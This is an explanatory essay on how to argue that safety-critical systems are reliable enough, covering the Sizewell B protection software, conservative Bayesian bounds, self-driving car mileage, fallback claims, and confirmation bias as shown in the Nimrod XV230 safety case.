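Published accounts of the Sizewell B reactor give two targets for its software-based protection system, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ failures per demand, because the regulators accepted the second in place of the first before they licensed the reactor. Littlewood reports that the software (the primary system) and its hard-wired back-up (the secondary system) together had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and that the weaker software target became acceptable once engineers judged the back-up to be ten times more reliable than they had thought.

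| | Primary system (software) | Secondary system (hard-wired) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requirement | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Claim at licensing | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |

Testing could demonstrate even the stricter software target, which needs about 46,000 failure-free demands for 99% confidence. The 1998 study group advised that safety cases in general should not depend on software being more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. Draft British nuclear guidance had already taken this approach, allowing no claim better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

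The figure for the two systems together is much harder to support. By the rule of three, a direct test would take 30 million demands without a failure. Multiplying the two systems' figures instead requires assuming that they fail independently, which is easier to believe of a computer and a hard-wired circuit than of two computer programs. The two systems also differ in what they cover. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British parliament, the designers intended the primary system to protect against all faults in the reactor and the secondary system to protect only against the "less unlikely" ones. For the rarest faults, the plant would depend only on the software and on the rarity of the faults.

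Operating experience has added little evidence about the failure rate. Nobody had reported a software failure at Sizewell B by 2007, but a reactor's protection system may face only about 60 demands in 30 years. A primary system ten times worse than its target would have a better than even chance of handling all 60 correctly.

The regulators therefore relied on judgement for the plant as a whole, and later designers have set stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, had a target of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's.

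### What happens if the argument is wrong

Littlewood noticed a gap in the regulators' reasoning at Sizewell B. They seemed to have some confidence in 10⁻⁴, but not enough, so they settled on 10⁻³ and then treated that figure as true. He asked what happens to the other 10% when a regulator is 90% confident in a claim.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, answer with a short formula. An assessor accepts a safety case for the claim that a system fails with probability at most qL on each demand. The assessor has confidence p that the claim is true. If it is false, the probability of failure is higher, but the assessor is sure that it is no worse than qH. The probability of an accident on the next demand is then at most

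p·qL + (1 − p)·qH

The quantity 1 − p is the doubt, meaning the probability that the claim is false although the assessor has accepted the argument for it. In their example, the assessor is 99% confident in a bound of 10⁻⁹, with a worst case of 10⁻³:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The result is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a developer who lowers the claimed figure barely changes the result, as changing one number at a time shows.

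| Change to the example | p | qL | qH | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Claim 1,000 times stricter | 99% | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Ten times less doubt | 99.9% | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Worst case 100 times milder | 99% | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁷ |

The stricter claim lowers the bound by about one part in 10,000. To lower the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁹ without improving the worst case, the assessor would have to reduce the doubt to one in a million. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes, the assessor would need a record of about a million earlier arguments of the same quality, all sound.

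Some engineers are uncomfortable with assigning a probability to a claim about a particular aircraft, because the claim is either true or false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, avoids this problem by imagining many newly certified airliner models. Suppose that 90% of them have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one on one flight in 100. A passenger who boards a new model and knows nothing more about it faces an accident risk of up to about one in 1,000. The doubt is now expressed as a proportion of aircraft models, which someone could in principle count.

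The formula's weakness is that its answer depends so heavily on qH. In a talk on the same work, Bishop and colleagues used an example with 90% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁶ and a worst case of 1, meaning certain failure. The bound on risk for the first flight is then one in ten, which is correct but too high to be useful to an airline. They acknowledge that false safety claims usually seem not to be "very dangerously wrong", so a realistic worst case would be much milder. The formula also gives only an upper bound, so the true risk may be far lower.

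No one can get realistic values of p and qH from the safety case itself. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often accepted claims have proved false, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, and how badly wrong they were. Those findings would also be exposure data, collected across an industry rather than from one product. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) adds that accident-free operation gradually lowers the bound and that fallback claims, weaker claims with their own support, can lower it from the start.

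Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had reached nearly the same formula while studying the risk that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only the risk of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. If a report puts that risk at one in a billion, but the chance of a serious flaw in the report is one in 1,000 and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in 1,000, the overall risk is just over one in a million. Ord and colleagues support their figure for the chance of a flaw with data on retracted medical papers. By one statistical estimate, journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all received the scrutiny that the leading journals get, and many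 errors never lead to a retraction.

Their best example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. An influential safety analysis had put the yearly risk from "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet, below two in a billion. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk the analysis estimated.

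The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in its safety analysis. The analysis relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and the planets and stars are still there. But observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so they would see a clean record even if such collisions often caused disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, and the risk came out even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. This is evidence against simply preferring exposure data to argument, because the exposure was enormous and interpreting it still required argument.

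Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, practically any other value is higher, so a flaw in the report is more likely to mean that the risk is understated than overstated. They also argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though no one can be certain that it is harmless, because not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. The formula matters only where there is a plausible way for the harm to come about, and a fast-moving lorry could cause harm in many plausible ways.

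### Why scenario tests need scenario frequencies

A developer might avoid arguing about the whole system by dividing driving into scenarios and testing the car in each, as ISO 21448 encourages. To get from the test results to a failure rate, however, the developer needs a second set of numbers:

total failure rate = sum of (scenario frequency × probability of failure in that scenario)

Suppose a car's fatal failures come from three scenarios.

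| Scenario met once in | Probability of a fatal failure | Deaths per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 100,000 miles | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 million miles | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁹ |

The total is 3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, less than a third of the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ that Kalra and Paddock used. If the rarest scenario is ten times as common as the developer thought, its contribution rises to 10⁻⁸ and the total to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The car would then be slightly worse than human drivers, even though no test result had changed.

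The developer can measure the frequencies with less driving than counting deaths would take. If the other figures in the table are right, the car stays below the human rate as long as it meets the rarest scenario no more than once in about 1.1 million miles. By the rule of three, driving 3.4 million miles without meeting it would support that limit with 95% confidence. This is about an eightieth of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. Ordinary cars with cameras could collect the data, and much of it would remain useful after a software update, though not all, because a car that brakes early or leaves large gaps changes how other drivers behave around it.

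This saving shrinks as the scenarios become rarer and deadlier. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles and always kills someone adds 10⁻⁸ per mile to the rate, and measuring how often it arises takes as much driving as counting the deaths. The sum also leaves out any scenario that nobody has listed.

Statisticians have a technique, importance sampling, for estimating the probability of a rare failure from a manageable number of tests. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains it with a car following another that may brake suddenly. (DNV is a Norwegian company that assesses and certifies industrial equipment.) The tester deliberately runs far more dangerous cases than normal driving contains and then corrects for having done so. Each result receives a weight:

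weight = frequency of the case in real driving ÷ frequency of the case in the tests

Say that the leading car brakes hard at close range in one of every 100,000 following episodes. The tester makes half of 10,000 simulated episodes hard-braking ones, and 50 of these end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 1/100,000 ÷ 1/2, or 1/50,000, so the estimated probability of a crash per episode is

50 × 1/50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁷

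With ordinary random sampling, the tester would need 10 million episodes on average to see one crash. The method needs far less simulation, but it relies on the one in 100,000 figure, which came from outside the tests. If drivers brake like that ten times as often, the same 50 crashes imply a crash probability of 10⁻⁶.

In the method DNV describes, the tester uses a statistical model to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and to choose the next tests near it. The tester also draws some cases from normal operation, in case the model is wrong, and then calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. In simulated trials with an adaptive cruise control and a small drone, this gave tighter bounds than random testing. DNV states that the bound holds only if the assumed mix of operating conditions is right and the simulator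 is close enough to reality. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of tests needed to estimate the second factor in the scenario sum but does not help to estimate the first.

### The reply from aviation

Aviation seems to refute this view. DO-178B, the guidance for aircraft software, sets no figure for the probability of remaining software errors, because its committee found no method of estimating that probability that it could trust at the level required. Regulators instead approve the software on evidence about how the developers designed, checked and documented it, and airliners have nevertheless become very safe.

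In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described this policy as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because no one could prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers called that a caricature. By 2011, others were citing Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to defend the policy, arguing that regulators cannot reasonably demand an impossible proof.

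The researchers who doubt the numbers accept the safety record. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that the service records of recent airliners "vindicate the claims made for their safety", and in 2007 that the most computerised generation seemed safer than its predecessors. It is less clear that the records confirm the billion-hour target, because Littlewood gives two figures that are hard to reconcile. He reports that whole aircraft were achieving about 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which would fit a rate of 10⁻⁹ for each of roughly 100 critical systems. But he also cites an estimate of about 10⁻⁷ for the software in each system, which is a hundred times higher than 10⁻⁹.

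His main answer is that everyone learned this afterwards. An airliner's record of many millions of flight hours is exposure data of the best kind, but the regulator who approved the first aircraft did not have it. Some types also lost a disproportionate number of aircraft early in their service lives, when the doubt formula puts the risk highest, although software may have had nothing to do with those losses. Airbus maintains that software did not directly cause any of the early A320 accidents.

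The record is still evidence for process-based certification, and probably better evidence than Littlewood and Strigini had in 1993. Each airliner that turns out as safe as its makers claimed gives a regulator more reason to trust the next claim from the same makers using the same methods. How far that trust extends depends on how similar the new system is to the earlier ones. Aircraft designers have traditionally changed a proven design in small steps, so most of each new model has already flown for years. A company that replaces its driving software with a newly trained neural network has no comparable operating history to rely on.

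## The view that argument supplies a starting confidence and operation must add the rest

A newly trained driving model has no operating history, but its developer usually has some reason to expect it to be safe. Several of the City researchers therefore propose that the safety case only has to justify enough confidence to start operating the system on a small scale, and that accident-free operation then has to justify the rest. They combine the initial confidence with the operating data using conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior consistent with the partial beliefs held beforehand.

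### From a partial belief to a bound on risk

An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. No safety case contains enough information to specify one, so assessors tend to pick a mathematically convenient prior. Zhao and colleagues warn that this is dangerous for very safe systems, because a record with few or no failures cannot correct a bad choice.

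Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the conservative method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only what the safety case supports, such as "I am 80% confident that the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000." As in the doubt formula, p is the confidence and qL is the claimed bound. Infinitely many priors fit the assessor's statement, including one that puts the 20% of doubt just above the claimed bound and one that puts it all on certain failure. The assessor must find the one that gives the most pessimistic answer after the operation observed so far.

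Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues proved that the worst prior always has a simple form. It puts probability p exactly at qL and the remaining 1 − p at a single higher value, z. After n demands without an accident, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an accident on the next demand as

[p·qL·(1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − p)·z·(1 − z)ⁿ] ÷ [p·(1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − p)·(1 − z)ⁿ]

The assessor chooses the failure probability, z, that makes this risk as large as possible. Before any operation, that is z = 1, or certain failure. One success rules that out, and the worst-case z keeps falling as the record of successes grows. If z were much higher than the worst case, the system would probably have had an accident by now, while a much lower z would add little risk.

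A short approximation is good enough for most purposes. If n is much smaller than 1/qL, then (1 − qL)ⁿ is close to 1. Dropping the last term of the denominator can only raise the result, which becomes

qL + [(1 − p)/p] × z(1 − z)ⁿ

The product z(1 − z)ⁿ is largest when z = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1/(e·n), with e ≈ 2.718. The bound is therefore roughly

qL + (1 − p)/(e·p·n)

With p = 80%, qL = 10⁻⁵ and n = 1,000, this comes to 10⁻⁵ + 9.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 10⁻⁴. This matches the example Bishop and colleagues published in 2024, in which an assessor who is 80% confident in 10⁻⁵ needs 1,000 accident-free demands before believing even 10⁻⁴.

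### How much the argument contributes

The same formula shows what a better argument is worth. Both columns below use a claimed bound of 10⁻⁵.

| Accident-free demands so far | Bound at 80% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

With a starting confidence of 99%, the assessor can believe a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ after about 41 demands, compared with 1,000 at 80%. An observer who initially treats every failure probability as equally likely would need about 10,000. Even the 80% argument therefore reduces the demands needed by nine-tenths, which is a good reason to think that arguments contribute to a claim about a failure rate.

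However, the calculation does not guarantee that the first demands will be safe. The assessor who is 80% confident must allow for about a one-in-five chance of an accident in the first 1,000 demands. At 99% confidence, the chance of an accident in the first 41 demands could still be 1%. A stricter claim also helps little. After 1,000 demands, at 80% confidence, claiming 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁵ would lower the bound only from 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.9 × 10⁻⁴.

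The method also applies to a habit that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues had noticed in real safety cases. An engineer who is 99% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 10⁻⁵ cautiously claims only 10⁻³, then treats that figure as certain. Before any operation this is too optimistic, because the 1% of doubt alone allows a failure probability of about 10⁻². But by the exact formula, four failure-free demands bring the bound below 10⁻³, so the habit is less reckless than it looks, as long as the demands represent real use.

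One drawback is that the bound never falls below qL, even after a billion demands without a failure. Real experts would surely become more optimistic. To get a lower bound, the assessor must add another belief, such as some confidence that the system is free of faults.

### What this means for self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND calculation. They imagined a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor who has some confidence, before road testing, that it has succeeded. They asked how many miles the cars must drive without a death before the assessor can be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

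In the worst case, a car that misses the goal is only just worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a safe one. If r is the human death rate and g the company's goal, then after n miles without a death

final odds = starting odds × e^((r − g)·n)

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If an assessor starts at 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, and the evidence from driving has to multiply them by about 2.1. If the assessor starts at 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, and the evidence has to multiply them by 171.

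| Confidence in the goal before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| No prior (RAND) | 275 million |

Zhao and colleagues published the figures for 10% and 90%, and the formula gives the one for 50%. RAND's fleet of 100 cars could drive 69 million miles in a little over three years instead of 12.5. But prior knowledge reduces the mileage only if the safety case gives the assessor roughly 50% confidence or more that the cars are 100 times safer than people. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, might justify starting at 90%. An assessor who started at 95% would need no miles and would be relying entirely on the argument.

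The saving is also fragile, because a single death during the test raises the distance their formula requires from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. They assume a good car may be almost perfect, with a death rate as low as one in a million billion miles. A death would be practically impossible in such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car missed its goal.

These mileages bound the probability that the car is worse than human drivers, whereas the formula (1 − p)/(e·p·n) + qL bounds the chance of a death in the next mile. With the same 90% starting confidence, the expected death rate falls to the human rate after about 3.8 million miles, when the assessor is still only 90.4% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. A 10% chance that the car is slightly worse than human drivers adds very little to expected deaths, but it rules out a claim of 95% confidence.

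The worst prior also depends on the question. For the confidence bound, it places the doubt just above the human death rate. For the expected rate after 3.8 million miles, it places the doubt at about one death in 3.8 million miles, 24 times the human rate. An assessor who used the first prior to answer the second question would get an expected death rate nearly ten times too low. Zhao and colleagues warn that such mistakes always make the result too optimistic, even though the assessor believes every assumption is conservative. A regulator who wants to limit expected deaths needs the expected rate, while one who wants to tell the public that the cars are very probably safer than human drivers needs the confidence bound. The regulator should choose between them before the test, because a developer would naturally prefer whichever requires fewer miles.

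### Fallback claims

Operation cannot reduce the risk of the first demands, so the argument has to reduce it. Fallback claims, which are weaker than the main claim but have their own support, do this by making the worst case in the doubt formula less severe. Strigini observes that safety analyses often contain material for such claims. This material would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and he thinks they are right to.

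Suppose the assessor who is 80% confident in 10⁻⁵ is also sure that the system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 whatever happens. The bound on the first demand is then

0.8 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.2 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴

Without the fallback claim, the bound was 0.2, so adding this modest claim reduces it about a thousandfold. After 1,000 accident-free demands, the fallback claim makes no difference, because the record has by then made failure rates much above one in 1,000 implausible. A stricter main claim lowers the bound only in the long run. This is a strong reason for a developer to spend the next month of analysis on the fallback claim.

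Fallback claims can also be wrong. If the assessor has 1% doubt about this one, and allows that the system could be certain to fail if the claim is false, the bound on the probability of failure on the first demand rises to about 2 × 10⁻³. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend several fallback claims, each weaker than the one before but held with more confidence. A robotaxi company might claim that its cars hardly ever fail to detect a pedestrian, then that an independent radar brakes for most of the pedestrians they miss, and finally that most collisions are survivable because the cars are limited to 15 miles per hour. The speed limit would still hold if the other two claims were false, and it is much easier to check than either of them.

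### Growing a fleet in stages

A developer can also limit early risk by operating only a few vehicles until they have built up a record. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast such a fleet may grow. It uses the probability that the fleet has no accident over a limited future period, rather than a failure rate. If that probability is high enough, the period is called the confidence horizon.

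The horizon is the future period over which the assessor can be 95% confident of no accidents, expressed as a multiple, k, of the operation already completed. The length of this horizon depends on how confident the assessor was at the start that the system is free of dangerous faults, or so nearly free that the remaining risk over the period is negligible.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Starting confidence needed |
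|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

If the argument is weak, a developer can predict safe operation for only a short period. To predict it for a period 100 times as long as the operating record, the assessor needs about as much confidence before counting the record as after, because the record adds almost nothing.

If a fleet stays the same size and k is 5, two accident-free months justify another ten. A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the horizon in calendar time is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed. For k = 5 that is 1.45, so one accident-free year justifies about 17 more months.

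In one of their examples, a company runs five industrial vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which immediately cuts the horizon to about ten months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A regulator could therefore use the calculation to set a production schedule.

Rushby argues in *Indefeasible Assurance* that aircraft certification already works this way, although nobody designed it to. A new airliner enters service in small numbers. Flight tests give enough confidence for the first six months, and experience from those months then supports the next six, when more aircraft are flying. If something goes wrong, the regulator can ground the fleet. Rushby's account requires more than 90% confidence at the start that the software has no dangerous faults, and he expects the safety case to supply it.

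Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, reach a similar position from the engineering side. They would let a company release a car once its expected safety is acceptable, even with considerable uncertainty, provided that feedback from the road quickly reduces that uncertainty. On this view, the safety case at release leaves open whether the car is safe enough. Other road users share the risk that it is not, without having agreed to do so.

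Bishop and colleagues think their method suits vehicles in closed settings such as mines, where neither the vehicle nor its surroundings change much. They recommend it for cars on public roads only during the early period. A single accident destroys all the confidence the method has built up, which is reasonable for a small test fleet but not for one so large that even acceptably safe cars will sometimes crash.

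### Repairing faults as they appear

All these calculations are for a system that does not change, but engineers repair software when it fails. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, argues that repairs can make the initial failure rate surprisingly unimportant.

Suppose that each time a fault causes a failure, engineers find and remove it with probability f, and that the fleet stays grounded while they try. The fault then causes 1/f failures on average before it is gone. If the software starts with N dangerous faults, and a failure leads to an accident with probability a, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's whole life is at most

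N × a ÷ f

The failure rate does not appear in this formula. Engineers need the same number of failures to remove a fault whether it causes them often or rarely, though rare failures may take decades to appear. Bishop's aircraft example assumes one dangerous fault, a one in ten chance that engineers remove it after each failure, and a one in 1,000 chance that a failure causes an accident. The expected totals for the fleet are then ten failures and 0.01 accidents.

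The software's original failure rate matters somewhat if the aircraft keep flying during repairs. With a three-month delay, the expected number of accidents doubles to 0.021, or about 1.3 accidents per billion flight hours over five years of growing sales. Without repairs, the rate would be 100 per billion. Making the original software 100 times more reliable, from one failure in 1,000 hours to one in 100,000, reduces the accident rate with repairs only by a factor of about four.

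This moves the burden of proof to three other numbers. Two are easier to measure than a rate of one in a billion, since companies can record how often they diagnose a failure correctly and how often a failure becomes an accident. The number of faults is harder to measure, and Bishop suggests estimating it from the history of similar systems. He also admits that early users may face a higher risk than later ones and that regulators did not accept arguments of this type. He thinks the argument might serve better as support for a claim that the software has no dangerous faults, in effect as a fallback. If that claim proved false, there would still be a 98% chance that the software never caused an accident.

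The argument is much weaker for a neural network. Engineers cannot eliminate the network's mistakes by removing a short list of faults one by one, and retraining the network to handle one situation may make it worse in another. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini warn that the failure probability of a learning system may go up after some repairs and down after others.

### When a clean record misleads

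The benefit of operating experience depends on what the record shows, and one way to misread the record is to assume that each test is independent of the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent and starts with too little confidence in the system, a long run of successes will eventually make the assessor less confident.

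For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the tests are independent and that the system fails one test in 10,000. The other 10% covers the possibility that the system would fail half the time in real use, but the tests are so alike that it either passes or fails them all. The assessor's 90% confidence rises to 95% after the first success, then falls to 87% after 10,000 successes and 47% after 30,000. It falls because a system that fails once in 10,000 tests has only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 in a row, while the bad system facing nearly identical tests has a 50% chance. The assessor might prefer to conclude that the system is better than expected, but a conservative prior does not allow this unless the safety case gives a reason for it.

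Software updates cause a different problem, because the driving record belongs to the old version. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven the 69 million miles without a death and then receives an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed in total because the assessor had a strong argument that the old version met its goal, but has a weaker one that the new version is no worse. A company that updates its software every week would struggle to drive even 19 million miles between updates.

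Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, discuss where confidence in an update could come from. For a repair, they would look at how often similar repairs have made similar systems less reliable. Adding an independent monitor supports a stronger claim, because the new version should fail dangerously only where the old one did. Even so, adding a monitor occasionally makes a system worse.

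The same question arises when a vehicle moves to a new place. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which the new environment contains fewer difficult scenarios, 9% instead of 14%, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no less safe there. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new environment, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the car meets its target. Adding 1,000 from the old environment raises this to 89.9%, close to the most that any amount of old experience could achieve, because its value is limited by how sure the assessor is that it carries over.

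The record may also lack important details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to let a car's planned movement go ahead. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a real danger. Salako and Muhammad found that when a log records both simply as "failure", conclusions drawn from it can be dangerously optimistic, even if the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

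If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, even a detailed log doesn't show whether the monitor was right. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using a model of how the other drivers would have behaved. The operating data meant to check the safety argument therefore depends partly on another argument, about driver behavior.

### Where the starting confidence comes from

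The most serious objection concerns p, the assessor's stated confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst case for everything the assessor leaves unspecified, but takes p as given. If an assessor claims 99% when 90% would have been right, the part of the bound that comes from doubt is 11 times too low, and theorems about worst-case priors cannot be used to detect the error.

Zhao and colleagues would base the starting confidence mainly on the record of similar systems, as Bertolino and Strigini proposed for the probability of perfection, and then reduce it somewhat in case the data are unreliable. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past successes, 80% confidence requires three earlier claims that were all true, and 99% requires 98. In the earlier example, moving from 80% to 99% saved the developer about 960 demands, but it would require 95 more sound arguments of the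 same kind. An industry might produce that many, but a single company probably could not.

Hardly anyone has compiled such a record. Strigini announced in 2025 that his group would analyse airworthiness directives, the orders that aviation regulators issue when they find a dangerous flaw in an aircraft already in service. Aviation is a good place to begin because airliners fly enough to reveal many false claims. In other industries, the record may make the arguments look more reliable than they are. A reactor protection system faces so few demands that a false claim about it may go undetected for the system's whole service life, and an analyst would then count that claim as true.

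Without a record, someone has to estimate p by judgement. Rushby asks how anyone could attach a probability to a safety case, and has no ready answer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a version of the Delphi method with language models as the panel. The panel members give separate estimates, then revise them after seeing one another's reasons. This makes the estimate easier to repeat and inspect, but it does not show that safety cases the panel rates at 90% are true nine times out of ten. Testing that would require following many such cases into operation and counting the failures.

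## The view that safety cases confirm what their authors already believe

If safety claims that assessors rate as 90% likely turn out to be true less often than that, one likely reason is that their authors wanted them to be true. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued this. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as "an argument for why the system is safe". Leveson objects that people writing such an argument will show confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports it and neglecting evidence that does not. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

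This bias can mislead a reviewer even when every reported result is true. Suppose a safe system passes a certain test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. A reviewer who starts at 50% confidence that the system is safe and sees one pass should move to 76%. But if the developer ran five independent versions of the test and included only a pass in the safety case, the reviewer should move to only 55%, because an unsafe system would pass at least one of the five 83% of the time. The reviewer cannot tell from the safety case how many versions the developer ran.

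In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) argued that companies avoid the bias when a regulator makes them follow a specific process. "It simply requires following the process," she wrote, so the company does not choose what to tell the regulator or ignore negative evidence.

However, whoever writes the required process can be biased too. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* points out that fixed rules amount to a claim that anyone who follows them will be safe, which is just as hard to prove. Peter Wilkinson regulated North Sea oil and gas for the British government in the 1990s and helped develop its safety case rules, so he was defending his own work. He also rejects Leveson's comparison with American nuclear submarines, because one navy runs a few classes of submarine, whereas many companies run offshore platforms and almost every platform is different. Detailed rules suit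 a uniform fleet, and writing them takes experience with similar machines.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, raised a different objection in the same discussion. He asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, it does not afflict the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf, often while working for the manufacturer (Ladkin, 2014). One contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a related discussion on the list, restated Leveson's charge as the claim that assessors wrongly conclude that a system is safe more often under a safety case regime than under one that requires specific precautions. That version can at least be tested, but another message in that discussion casts doubt on it, because some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime.

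### The Nimrod safety case

Critics most often cite the loss of XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct (executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). Three design changes had together created the danger: the manufacturers fitted the first duct in about 1969, added another in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

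New regulations in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems listed the fire hazard, as number H73, but never assessed it properly. When the company handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, since H73 was in both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much work was unfinished. The project team signed off the reports without reading them carefully, and QinetiQ signed them off without having read any of them.

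The project team then had to settle the unfinished hazards, and classified H73 as "Tolerable". Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable", according to a news report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. He admitted that the grade should have been higher. Army Technology reports that he called having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe a "fundamental design flaw".

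The conclusion of the finished Nimrod safety case was that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, called the result "paper safety", meaning that people produce documents about safety instead of making the aircraft safer. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his finding that "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases had similar problems, including great length, obscure language and consultants who might never have seen the aircraft they were writing about.

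Part of this story fits Leveson's argument closely. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork. In November 2004, while they were still working on it, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but they did not reconsider H73 in response.

Other parts of the Nimrod case fit this view less well. Concealing unfinished work and signing unread reports are failures of honesty and diligence that would undermine any method. The project team also failed to follow a required process, its own safety management plan, so the case is weak evidence for Leveson's view that a required process avoids the problem. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident, and he wanted the ministry to keep using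 safety cases. BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

### What studies have found

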